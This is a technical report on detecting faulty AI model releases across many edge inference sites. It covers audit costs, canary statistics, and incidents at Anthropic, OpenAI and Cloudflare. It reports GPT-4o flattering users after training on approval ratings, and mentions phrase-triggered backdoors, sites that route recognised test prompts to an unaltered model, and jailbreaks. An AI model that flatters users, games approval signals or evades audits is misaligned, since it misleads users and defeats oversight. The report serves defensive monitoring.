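Physical access is a bigger problem at the edge than in a large data centre. An exchange may have no staff, and several companies' contractors may hold keys to it. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated hardware protections of this kind, and the processor makers Intel and AMD responded that the protections are not designed to stop such attacks. The security of an attested site therefore also depends on locks, cameras and sensors that detect an open cabinet.

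Attestation is a strong check when an operator wants to know what a tenant has loaded, because the tenant usually controls its machine over the network and never enters the building. It is weaker when a supplier wants to know what an operator has done with the supplier's model, because the operator has physical access to the machines. Ansari lists subverted attestation and false claims about the model among the threats from a deployer.

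### An audit of 1,000 sites

Moonshot's full 2026 test takes too much compute to run every day at 1,000 sites. It took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours, so an operator running the same release at 1,000 sites would need 240,000 GPU-hours a day to test them all. It makes sense to run the test once on each new release, before any site receives it.

The operator could ask each of Bruckner's 16 combinations 15 times, or replay 20 answers of 500 tokens from each site. Bruckner collected 326,047 responses for $34.44, or about a hundredth of a cent each. The estimate below uses $3 per million tokens for the replayed answers, in line with the "few dollars" that Karvonen and colleagues suggest.

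| | One-word answers | Token replay |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per site per day | 240 | 20 |
| Requests across the network | 240,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per day | About $25 | About $30, plus the replay |
| False alarms per day if every site is correct | About 95 | About 10 |
| What the auditor needs | Sample answers from a trusted copy | Weights, seeds and a baseline for each GPU type |
| What it should detect | Most swaps for a different model | Also 4-bit weights or an 8-bit cache |

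Either audit costs roughly $10,000 a year, and its requests are a tiny fraction of the illustrative site's 1.7 million a day. Staff time is the larger expense. If one site has the wrong model, the one-word test has about a 90% chance of catching it, but it also raises about 95 false alarms. The operator could investigate only sites that fail three days in a row. If the errors were independent, that would leave about one false alarm (1,000 × 0.095³ ≈ 0.9), but it would catch only 74% of the wrong models and take three days.

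The errors are probably not independent, because a model that resembles the approved one will tend to pass every day. Bruckner's error rates also come from comparing different models, and a quantized copy of the same model may be harder to detect. Token replay is the better daily test for an operator that has the weights. The operator can use new prompts to retest the ten or so sites that fail the same morning, which should eliminate most of the false alarms.

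Some faults would still go undetected. A site that runs the wrong release for six hours has only a one in four chance of being tested in that time, so the test will probably miss the fault unless the site also checks its files or sends an attestation whenever the software restarts. If one of a site's eight servers is wrong, the load balancer may send that server only two or three of the 20 prompts, so the auditor should test each server directly. A semantic cache could answer the repeated question about a random number with one stored reply, which would make a correct model look wrong, or a wrong one look right if the reply was stored before the model was swapped. Test requests must therefore bypass the cache, and the operator needs to check the cache's contents separately.

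The operator should also include a few prompts that the safety filter must block, since harmless prompts don't show whether the filter is working. It is much harder to detect a model fine-tuned to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, because the auditor would have to guess the phrase. A dishonest site could also recognise the test prompts and send them to an unaltered copy of the model. Varying the wording and sending the prompts from ordinary customer accounts makes them harder to recognise.

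The daily audit also can't reach a server that has lost its connection to the control plane but still answers nearby users. A fault in the approved release will pass the audit at all 1,000 sites, because the auditor's reference copy has the same fault.

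## Two faulty model releases that were noticed late

Anthropic and OpenAI have both deployed approved releases and learned from users that the answers were bad. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made its Claude models worse for about a month. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. These releases kept returning fluent text and the servers looked healthy, whereas ordinary software usually crashes, slows down or returns an error when it breaks.

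### Claude in the summer of 2025

The three Claude faults were in different parts of the serving system, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One was a routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Another was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The third was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It disrupted a fast, approximate method for discarding all but the highest-scoring candidates before the model picks each token.

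| Fault | Effect | Models and dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4 |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Odd characters or broken code in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler bug | The system chose poorer answers too often | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

The routing error affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, and the share rose from August 29, according to Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic opened the incident in early September, about four weeks after the error began, and had mitigations in place for all three faults by September 12. Developers were already posting Claude's bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August,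 as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports, and some people suspected that Anthropic had quietly switched models.

Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults at first. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs as well as TPUs, and the symptoms differed by platform, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Benchmarks are also bad at finding faults that spoil only a few answers. If a model normally gets 80% of test questions right and a fault spoils 1% of its answers, the score drops by less than one point. With 1,000 fresh questions, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points. Detecting a one-point drop reliably would take about 25,000 questions for each of the two releases being compared. If the test requests reach only healthy servers, adding more questions will not reveal the fault.

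Mike Hearn criticised the engineering more directly in a comment on the forum Hacker News. He noted that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed the outputs, when a proper unit test would fail automatically if they were wrong, and that the company's planned remedy was mainly more evaluations. His criticism is fair, because engineers could run the fast token-selection step and an exact version on the same scores, on every type of chip, and compare the results. This would take much less computation than running 25,000 questions, and nobody would have to judge whether an answer is good. It would not have caught the routing error, though, because each server could have passed the test on its own.

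Routing also affects who notices a fault. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites have a bad release, so that 1% of requests get a bad answer. If the load balancer spread requests evenly across all sites, someone who asked 20 questions would have an 18% chance of getting at least one bad answer and would probably dismiss it as a fluke. An edge network normally sends people to a nearby site, so 99% of users would see nothing wrong and the other 1% would get the bad release every time. Those users can reproduce the fault, but when an engineer at head office repeats their question, the request goes to a different site and gets a good answer. Support staff therefore need a way to send a test request to the site the user reached.

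Privacy rules can slow this work further. According to InfoQ, Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports "without sacrificing user privacy", which suggests that its engineers could not simply read the conversations. An operator that has promised zero data retention has no stored conversations to read, but it can let users attach a conversation to a complaint, which gives engineers the full text with the user's consent.

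### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic had a similar episode the following year and described more fully how the faults got past its tests. Its account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers three changes to products including Claude Code, the company's programming assistant.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

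On March 26, Anthropic shipped an update meant to make it faster and cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour, by deleting the model's old reasoning once. A bug made the software delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. The update had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to the display, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

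On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request. The new line instructed the model to keep final answers under about 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on April 20.

None of these changes altered the model's weights, and Anthropic found that its inference layer was unaffected. An audit of remote sites would not have detected the fault, because the faulty version was the approved one.

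The March 26 bug did show up in telemetry. Because it deleted the reasoning, requests no longer matched the text the servers had cached. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. An edge operator can watch for a sudden drop in cache hit rates after each release.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions in the meantime, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Users told Fortune or wrote online that the company's responses had left them feeling "gaslit". Anthropic could have said early on, with little downside, that it was investigating and had not yet ruled anything out.

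Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version that customers get. An edge operator's canary sites, the first to receive a change, should likewise run exactly what the other sites will run. If they have extra debugging software or a special display, they are testing a release that no other site will run.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

The GPT-4o fault was in the model's training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

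The model did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests before its release. In an A/B test, a small group of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and those who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the good test results, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

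The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI uses thumbs-up feedback as one of the measures in these tests, and it had just trained the model to earn that feedback. If an edge operator had used approval ratings to decide whether to continue a staged rollout, users would have rated the flattering model well at each stage and the control plane would have sent it to more sites. The operator needs at least one measure that was not used to train the model, such as how often the model corrects false statements in users' questions.

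OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The first fix came roughly 80 hours after the first users got the update, and the rollback finished a day or two after that. Even an instant rollback would have left users with the flattering model for more than three days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all used this model.

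Changing the prompt was a sensible first step. A prompt is a few kilobytes of text, so an operator could send a corrected one to thousands of sites in minutes, while the weights may take up many gigabytes. But Anthropic's 100-word limit was also a small prompt change, and it made the model worse at programming. An operator should write and test a few emergency prompts in advance, when it has time to check for side effects.

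OpenAI also admits that it did not announce the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle. On an edge network, an unannounced update would hurt tenants as well as users. A dental practice that doesn't know its model changed on Thursday may spend days checking its own software for the cause of Friday's odd answers. Early incident notices can be vague too. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on October 27, listed three affected parts of the company's programming interface but did not at first specify whether answers were slow, missing or wrong. A tenant might reasonably wait out slow answers, but should stop using a model that gives wrong ones.

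### Incidents that trigger an alarm

Faults that cause errors are much easier to detect. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyses all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft inference platform from April to June 2025. Engineers assigned each incident a single cause, and they agreed about 90% of the time when they relabelled a sample of 31.

| Cause | Incidents | Share | Most common forms |
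|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Badly configured deployments, faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during rollouts, badly set alerts |

Automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them. In almost half of the cases (48%), engineers only watched, often because the fault cleared up without help. They fixed 28% with an urgent change to code or settings, 10% by adding capacity, 9% by restarting machines and 4% by sending traffic elsewhere. They resolved one incident by deleting a deployment. Rollback does not have its own category, so some of the urgent changes may have been rollbacks. A quarter of April's incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of May's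 took more than about 49 hours.

All 156 incidents have an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when a request fails. Invalid outputs account for about a fifth of the configuration failures, or roughly five incidents. In one, a model under heavy load produced malformed speech data, which caused errors when other software tried to read it. A flattering answer from GPT-4o, however, is valid text, so the server returns a success code.

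The study therefore provides good evidence about outages but very little about how often models give bad answers. Bad answers may have been rare on Microsoft's platform, or nobody may have opened a high-severity incident for them. In either case, the 74% detection rate does not apply to them.

Even ordinary errors may be harder to detect at the edge. Ranganathan and colleagues found that monitoring could be slow to detect problems on services with little traffic. A site with 2,000 requests a day receives about seven every five minutes, so a single failure produces an error rate of 14%. An alarm set at 5% would go off at every failure. The operator has to measure over a longer period or combine data from several sites.

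### How many requests a canary needs

Canary sites protect the rest of a network only if they handle enough requests for the fault to appear. Suppose a fault spoils a fraction p of answers, independently of one another. The chance that n answers are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, so that there is a 95% chance of at least one bad answer, gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. The table shows the resulting waits for sites that each serve 2,000 requests a day.

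| Share of answers with the fault | Requests needed | One canary site | 100 canary sites, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 19 | 14 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 14 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 days | 3.6 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | About 4 years | 15 days |

Few operators would hold up a release for 15 days, so a single canary site is too slow to catch a 1-in-10,000 fault. A hundred sites are enough if someone combines their results. If staff at each site check only the model's answers there, they still have to wait 15 days.

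The calculation also assumes that the fault can occur at every canary site. The TPU fault in Claude could appear only on TPUs. If a fault affects one type of GPU, and only five of the 100 canary sites have it, those five handle 10,000 requests a day and the time needed rises from 3.6 hours to three days. An operator should choose several canary sites with each type of hardware and run the test long enough to include unusual patterns of use, such as a user resuming a conversation after an hour.

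### Seeing a fault and recognising it

At its worst, the Claude routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a sample of 19 would probably have included at least one affected request. Anthropic was handling far more requests than that, but its monitoring could not reliably detect the affected answers.

If reviewers examine a share s of the answers and recognise a bad one with probability r, the number of requests in the formula rises to 3/(p × s × r). With a 1-in-10,000 fault, a 1% sample and reviewers who recognise half of the bad answers they read, that comes to 6 million requests. The 100 canary sites would need 30 days to handle them, compared with 3.6 hours for the fault merely to occur.

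Slow recognition of faults is a reason to keep the canary group fairly small. A hundred sites would give users about 20 bad answers a day, and 1,000 sites about 200. If staff took 80 hours to recognise the fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the smaller group would give about 67 bad answers and the larger one about 670. An operator could start with enough sites to cover each type of hardware it uses, and expand only after people have read some of the answers.

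Sycophancy is a different statistical problem. The earlier GPT-4o was presumably sycophantic sometimes too, so the operator has to show that the rate has risen. If 2% of the old release's answers were sycophantic and 3% of the new one's, rating about 3,800 answers from each would usually reveal the difference, and another model could do much of the rating. 100 canary sites would handle that many answers in less than an hour. OpenAI had enough users in its A/B test to do this, or could easily have recruited them, but it had no release test for sycophancy at the time and has since added one.

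Evaluations can miss faults that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's models gradually began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and no evaluation picked this up. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, a safety researcher who had noticed a few of these mentions asked colleagues to count the words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI did not think this was serious at the time and found the cause only around the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

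OpenAI traced the cause by dividing the answers by setting. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they were about 78 times as frequent in its answers as in the rest. OpenAI then found that a training reward meant for that personality had favoured these words, and that their overuse had spread to answers without it. By then the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, and it came to overuse them too. This fault was harmless, but a more serious one could pass from one release to the next in the same way, so the previous release may also have it.

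An edge operator could make the same comparison by site, GPU type and release, using only word counts from each site. Someone would still have to decide which words to count. Comparing the frequencies of all common words between the old and new releases would probably have flagged "goblin", but not bad medical advice written in ordinary words.

Users remain the best source of information about unexpected faults, although their complaints are hard to interpret. In autumn 2025, people reported that OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, had become worse, but neither OpenAI's overall product metrics nor its staff's own experience showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week only testing possible explanations. The team found several small faults but no single large one that explained the complaints. Answers were slightly worse on some older hardware,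 which OpenAI removed from service. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the software restricted the choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

The team had first improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also looked for links between hourly user retention (whether people kept using Codex) and details such as the software version, server cluster and hardware type. The results gave some support to the suspicion about older machines. Retention is useful at the edge because an operator can measure it without reading any text, but prices and holidays affect it as well as bad answers.

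An edge operator could label every answer with a short code that identifies the site, server, GPU type and release that produced it. A patient who gets bad advice from a dental practice's AI receptionist will complain to the practice, which may know nothing about the operator. The tenant's application therefore has to save the code and pass it on with the complaint. With ten complaints, the operator can see whether they share a site, GPU type or release, even if it never learns what the patients asked.

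## A faulty model file sent to every server

Canary sites protect a network only if changes go to them first. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare sent a faulty file to every server on its network without trying it anywhere first, and much of its traffic failed for about three hours. The file was an input to a machine-learning model, so the outage is probably the closest public precedent for a bad model release on a large edge network.

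The model is part of Bot Management, a Cloudflare product that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. It scores requests as they pass through Cloudflare's servers, and website owners use the scores to decide whom to block. The model bases each score on "features", individual traits of a request. Every five minutes, Cloudflare rebuilds the file that lists these features and sends it to all its machines, because bot operators keep changing their methods.

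### From a permission to a crash

In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traces the fault to a database query that listed a table's columns. The database had two tables with the same name, one in a section called "default" and an underlying copy in a section called "r0". The account that ran the query could see only the table in "default", so the query had never needed to specify a section. At 11:05 UTC, to improve security, engineers began giving accounts explicit permission to see the table in "r0" as well. The query then returned duplicate features.

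To save time, each server reserves memory for the features in advance, up to a limit of 200. The model normally used about 60, and the faulty file had more than 200. (Prince also describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so one of these figures must be loose.)

The limit worked, but the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that processes each request, had no code for handling a file that exceeded it. The proxy crashed, and visitors to customers' websites got an error page. Every server could have kept using the good file it had been running a few minutes earlier.

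### Why the fault came and went

Engineers were updating the database one part at a time. The query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good one otherwise. The network received a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so it repeatedly failed and recovered. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes the same pattern from outside the network, where services worked at one check, failed at the next and then worked again.

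Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack because internal faults do not usually fix themselves. By coincidence, the company's status page went down at the same time. Because the page runs on another company's machines, an attack on both seemed more likely. The first symptom the engineers investigated also misled them. It appeared in Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy, and they tried limiting accounts and redirecting traffic there. The pattern of failure and recovery ended only when every part of the database was producing bad files.

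Cloudflare rolled out the database change gradually, but the resulting files went to every server at once, which made the diagnosis harder. The same could happen to an AI operator that builds a list of blocked phrases from a database and sends it out automatically. If every server records which version of the list it has loaded, engineers can check whether failures began with a particular version. Cloudflare's engineers would probably have found the cause sooner with a chart of errors against file versions.

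### Where the three hours went

| Period (UTC) | Minutes | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 11:28 to 13:37 | 129 | Engineers look for the cause and settle on the feature file |
| 13:37 to 14:24 | 47 | They prepare an older file, stop the new ones and test the older file |
| 14:24 to 14:30 | 6 | They send the older file to every server |

The main outage therefore lasted 182 minutes, although Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan the company published in December, gives about two hours and ten minutes. Diagnosis took 71% of the 182 minutes and sending out the older file took 3%, so a faster distribution system would barely have shortened the outage.

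Engineers reduced the damage before they were sure of the cause. At 13:05 they made Workers KV and Cloudflare's login service, Access, fall back to an older version of the proxy, which the file affected less. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06. In the meantime, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard, where customers change their settings. Cloudflare's debugging software also made the outage worse by using a lot of processor time to add detail to each error report.

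Some customers redirected visitors to their own servers without waiting for Cloudflare to fix the problem. ThousandEyes detected the first of these changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare confirmed the problem. The social network X switched at about 13:40. Its network delay in Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds, but the site worked. Customers that bypassed Cloudflare also lost its bot protection. A tenant of an AI edge network could prepare a similar fallback to a central data centre, but it should check whether its safety filter would still apply there.

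### The proxy that returned zeros

At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an older proxy to the newer one. When the older proxy received the bad file, it kept running and returned no errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, which marked all visitors as probable bots. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away real people, and those who did not use it noticed nothing.

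A silent fault like this could be worse in an AI safety filter. If a filter gives every prompt a danger score of zero, it lets everything through, and few users will complain. An operator can detect this without reading any text by counting how many prompts the filter flags. Suppose it normally flags 1%. A site that handles 20 requests a second would expect about 60 flags in five minutes, so getting none would be a clear sign of trouble. A small site with 2,000 requests a day would expect only 20 flags a day, or three every 3.6 hours, and about one in 20 of those 3.6-hour periods would have none by chance (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). For small sites, it is better to test the filter every few minutes with a prompt it must block and raise an alarm if the prompt gets through.

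### The kill switch on December 5

Prince's post-mortem listed four remedies, including stricter checks on files that Cloudflare generates itself and "more global kill switches", which turn a feature off everywhere at once. The next day, jmason.ie's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) criticised the post-mortem for omitting a slow, staged rollout of configuration (the settings and data files that software reads while it runs). The criticism was fair, and the omission became a problem within three weeks.

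On December 3, the developers of React, a tool for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server by sending it a single request. Cloudflare's firewall could block such requests, but it inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of each one. Engineers began raising this limit to 1 megabyte in a staged rollout. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size and was not needed that day, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch. That second change went through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds.

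The engineers followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever used the switch on a rule of this type, whose action is to run another set of rules. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule should have produced. There were none, and the proxy returned an error. Cloudflare (2025) gives the sequence: the change went out at 08:47, an automatic alert followed at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back at 09:12. For about 25 minutes the fault affected customers that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. (*Code Orange* gives the same percentage as a share of applications.)

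This time the newer proxy was unaffected. Using two different proxies limited the damage in both outages, but engineers had to test every change on both.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours kill switches, but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity and can fail in unforeseen ways. An AI operator could easily repeat this fault. If it turns off a misbehaving safety filter, the router may still require a score from that filter for every answer. The operator therefore has to test the switch on every type of filter it might need to turn off, and include the software that uses the filter's results in each test.

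### How health measurements gate each stage

Cloudflare had long released its software in stages, and after December it decided to do the same with configuration. Each team that owns a service must define in advance the measurements that show whether a release is working, the order and speed of the rollout, and the steps for reversing it. A new release first handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, then traffic from some free customers, then a growing share of all traffic. At each stage, software compares the measurements with the team's limits and continues, pauses or reverts the release, and it can revert without waiting for a person.

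Brahmbhatt and colleagues give an example of such a limit, in which server errors must stay below 0.1% of requests over the past ten minutes. The system can calculate this error rate for only the machines at the current stage, which it selects by the labels "tier" and "color". A local fault barely changes the network-wide average. If the new release handles 1% of traffic and fails on 5% of its requests, the error rate for the whole network rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

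Bad releases trip the limit quickly. If there were no errors before the release, and a share e of requests then starts to fail, the ten-minute average reaches 0.1% after:

t = 10 minutes × 0.001 / e

| Share of requests that fail | Time until the limit is reached |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 seconds |
| 5% | 12 seconds |
| 1% | 1 minute |
| 0.2% | 5 minutes |
| 0.05% | Never |

In practice it takes a little longer, because the monitoring software collects measurements at intervals. A team can lower its limit to catch smaller faults if it accepts more false alarms. Cloudflare's tests against past incidents show how soon a given limit would have stopped a bad release. Engineers have cut the time to run a batch of these tests from about 30 hours to two.

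A limit on server errors would have stopped the November file at the first stage that used the newer proxy. The file would have passed a stage that used only the older proxy, because a score of zero is not an error. The GPT-4o update that flattered users would also have passed such a limit. For a model release, the operator also needs limits on measurements such as the share of prompts the model refuses, the share the filter flags and the score on a set of test questions. Each stage has to last long enough for the slowest of these measurements to reveal a problem. A crash is obvious in a minute, but a rare kind of bad answer may take days to appear at the canary sites.

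### The repairs

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on May 1 that the repairs were complete. The main one is Snapstone, a new system that packages a configuration change and sends it through the same health checks as new software, with automatic reversal. Teams could do this before, but each had to build much of the process itself, and many changes went out without it. According to Cloudflare, internal configuration changes "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly, so some presumably still do.

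Servers also now keep the last good file where they can. If the bot model receives a feature file it cannot read, it continues using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no old file, each service has its own rule for whether to let traffic through unchecked or refuse it. For bot scores, Cloudflare lets traffic through because most website owners would rather admit a few bots than have their sites go offline.

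A site that rejects every update and keeps using its old file will look healthy while its safety filter falls weeks behind, so it should report the file's age and raise an alarm when the file gets too old. Keeping the old file also doesn't protect against a new file that loads properly but contains bad rules, which only the health measurements can catch.

Cloudflare has also started to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. It updates Workers, which runs customers' own programs, for free customers first and for the most critical groups last. In one week in April 2026, the Workers deployment process started more than 50 times, often with several releases spreading at once. An AI operator could group its customers the same way, provided the first group uses the same models and GPUs as the later ones.

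The last repair concerned access to Cloudflare's own tools. The company protects them with its own security products, so an outage can lock out the engineers who need to fix it. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes an earlier case. At 14:02, engineers proposed shutting down the firewall worldwide, but they could not do it until 14:07 because the login service was down. Some staff had also lost their access because they did not use the control panel often enough. Few people had practised the procedure for bypassing the login service. Security systems slowed the engineers again in November and December 2025.

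By May 2026, Cloudflare had backup login routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff had practised the emergency procedures in a drill on April 7. Given what happened in 2019, the drill may be more valuable than the backup routes. An edge operator should be especially careful that logging in to its control plane never depends on the edge sites it controls.

### A test in February 2026

Halfway through this work, the repair programme triggered another Cloudflare outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet in blocks called prefixes. Staff used to remove a customer's prefixes by hand when asked. To make this safer, engineers wrote a task to regularly look up and delete the prefixes awaiting deletion.

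The task's request included the label "pending_delete" with no value. The server treated the empty value as if there were no label and returned every customer's prefixes, which the task began to delete. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the task started at 17:56 and that an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, and the customers' services at those addresses were unreachable.

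The damage was limited because the task worked through its list gradually, withdrawing an average of about 22 prefixes a minute. At that rate, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all. A person, not an automatic check, stopped it after 50 minutes. An alarm on the number of withdrawals could have gone off in the first few minutes.

Stopping the task did not restore any prefixes. About 800 still had their settings, so customers could restore many of them through the dashboard from 19:19, and Cloudflare restored the rest of this group by about 20:30. For the other 300 or so, the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to recover those settings and send them to every machine on the network, which took until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to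 23:03, which is 5 hours and 7 minutes. The stated figure is probably a subtraction error.

The February outage only partly tested the repairs, since the system that could have restored an earlier state quickly was not yet in use. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, considers this unavoidable, because a risk that a company knows about and is working on remains until the work is finished. There is also little evidence from after the repairs. In August 2026, Cloudflare's list of post-mortems showed no later outage, but it also left out the February one.

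The planned remedies include a circuit breaker, which halts any process that withdraws or deletes too much too quickly. An AI operator would want one for its model files and tenants' settings, but the breaker would also stop an emergency withdrawal of a dangerous model from 1,000 sites, because that looks exactly like a runaway deletion. Authorised staff therefore need a way to override the breaker. The operator could also withdraw the model by blocking requests to it and deleting its files later, which makes a mistaken withdrawal much easier to undo.

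### Seconds or hours

In 2019, Cloudflare deliberately skipped staged rollout for its firewall rules so that it could block new attacks quickly. The rules usually reached every machine in about 2.3 seconds, while ordinary software took hours or days. On July 2, 2019, a single badly written rule used up the processing capacity of Cloudflare's servers worldwide. The company lost about 80% of its traffic, and the outage lasted 27 minutes. Afterwards, it planned to roll out ordinary rules in stages and keep the instant route for active attacks.

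The React flaw shows why Cloudflare wanted to keep that route. Its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports attempts to exploit the flaw within hours of disclosure. By December 11, the emergency firewall rules had matched 582 million requests, peaking at 12.7 million in one hour. Many came from scanning tools, some of which security companies use, and most were probably aimed at websites that were not vulnerable. Even so, a two-day rollout would have left many vulnerable websites exposed while criminals were looking for them.

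Staged rollout also slows down every deployment, as Gergely points out in *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes*. He thinks smaller companies should usually do without it. Cloudflare is large enough to justify it and has chosen to use it. In its December plan, Cloudflare called near-instant changes useful but "rarely necessary", and in 2026 it argued that the design of the system around a vulnerability matters more than how fast the patch arrives. Cloudflare had an obvious reason to take this view after two recent worldwide outages, but the timelines support it.

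In July 2019, November 2025 and December 2025, the first automatic alert came about three minutes after the failures began or the change went out. Holding each change at a few sites for five minutes would probably have exposed all three faults, if those sites included both proxies and the common customer settings. Five minutes is a small delay when attackers need hours. None of the three changes was urgent. The 2019 rule was a minor improvement in a test mode that blocked nothing, the November file was a routine refresh, and the December change turned off a tool nobody was using. Engineers were rolling out a separate, urgent change in December, the larger inspection limit, in stages.

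An AI operator faces this choice when someone finds a jailbreak, a form of words that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and posts it online. Suppose people use the jailbreak 500 times an hour across 1,000 sites that each handle 20 requests a second, or 72 million requests an hour in total. The operator has a new safety filter that blocks it, but there is a 2% chance that the filter has a fault that makes it also refuse 5% of honest requests. If the operator sends the filter everywhere at once and needs an hour to notice and reverse a fault, the expected cost is:

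0.02 × 0.05 × 72 million = 72,000 wrongly refused requests

Waiting an hour to test the filter would instead allow up to 500 harmful answers. The operator should wait if the jailbreak makes the model write rude poems, but 72,000 refusals may be justified if it makes the model produce working malware.

A five-minute hold makes the choice much easier. It allows about 42 more harmful answers, but ten canary sites would handle 60,000 requests in that time. If the old filter refused 1% of them, a faulty new one would raise refusals from about 600 to well over 3,000. A smaller fault could still get through, because a rise from 1% to 1.1% would add only about 60 refusals, which might be chance. The operator therefore has to keep watching after the filter has reached every site.

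The emergency change should also be as narrow as possible. A rule that blocks the wording of one jailbreak is far less likely to refuse honest requests than a retrained classifier. People will find new wordings, but perhaps not for a few hours, which gives the operator time to stage the classifier properly. It is also sensible to run the classifier first without letting it block anything. Even then it has to start at a few sites, because a classifier that shares a GPU with the main model could use up the memory. The 2019 rule was also running without blocking anything when it used up the processors.

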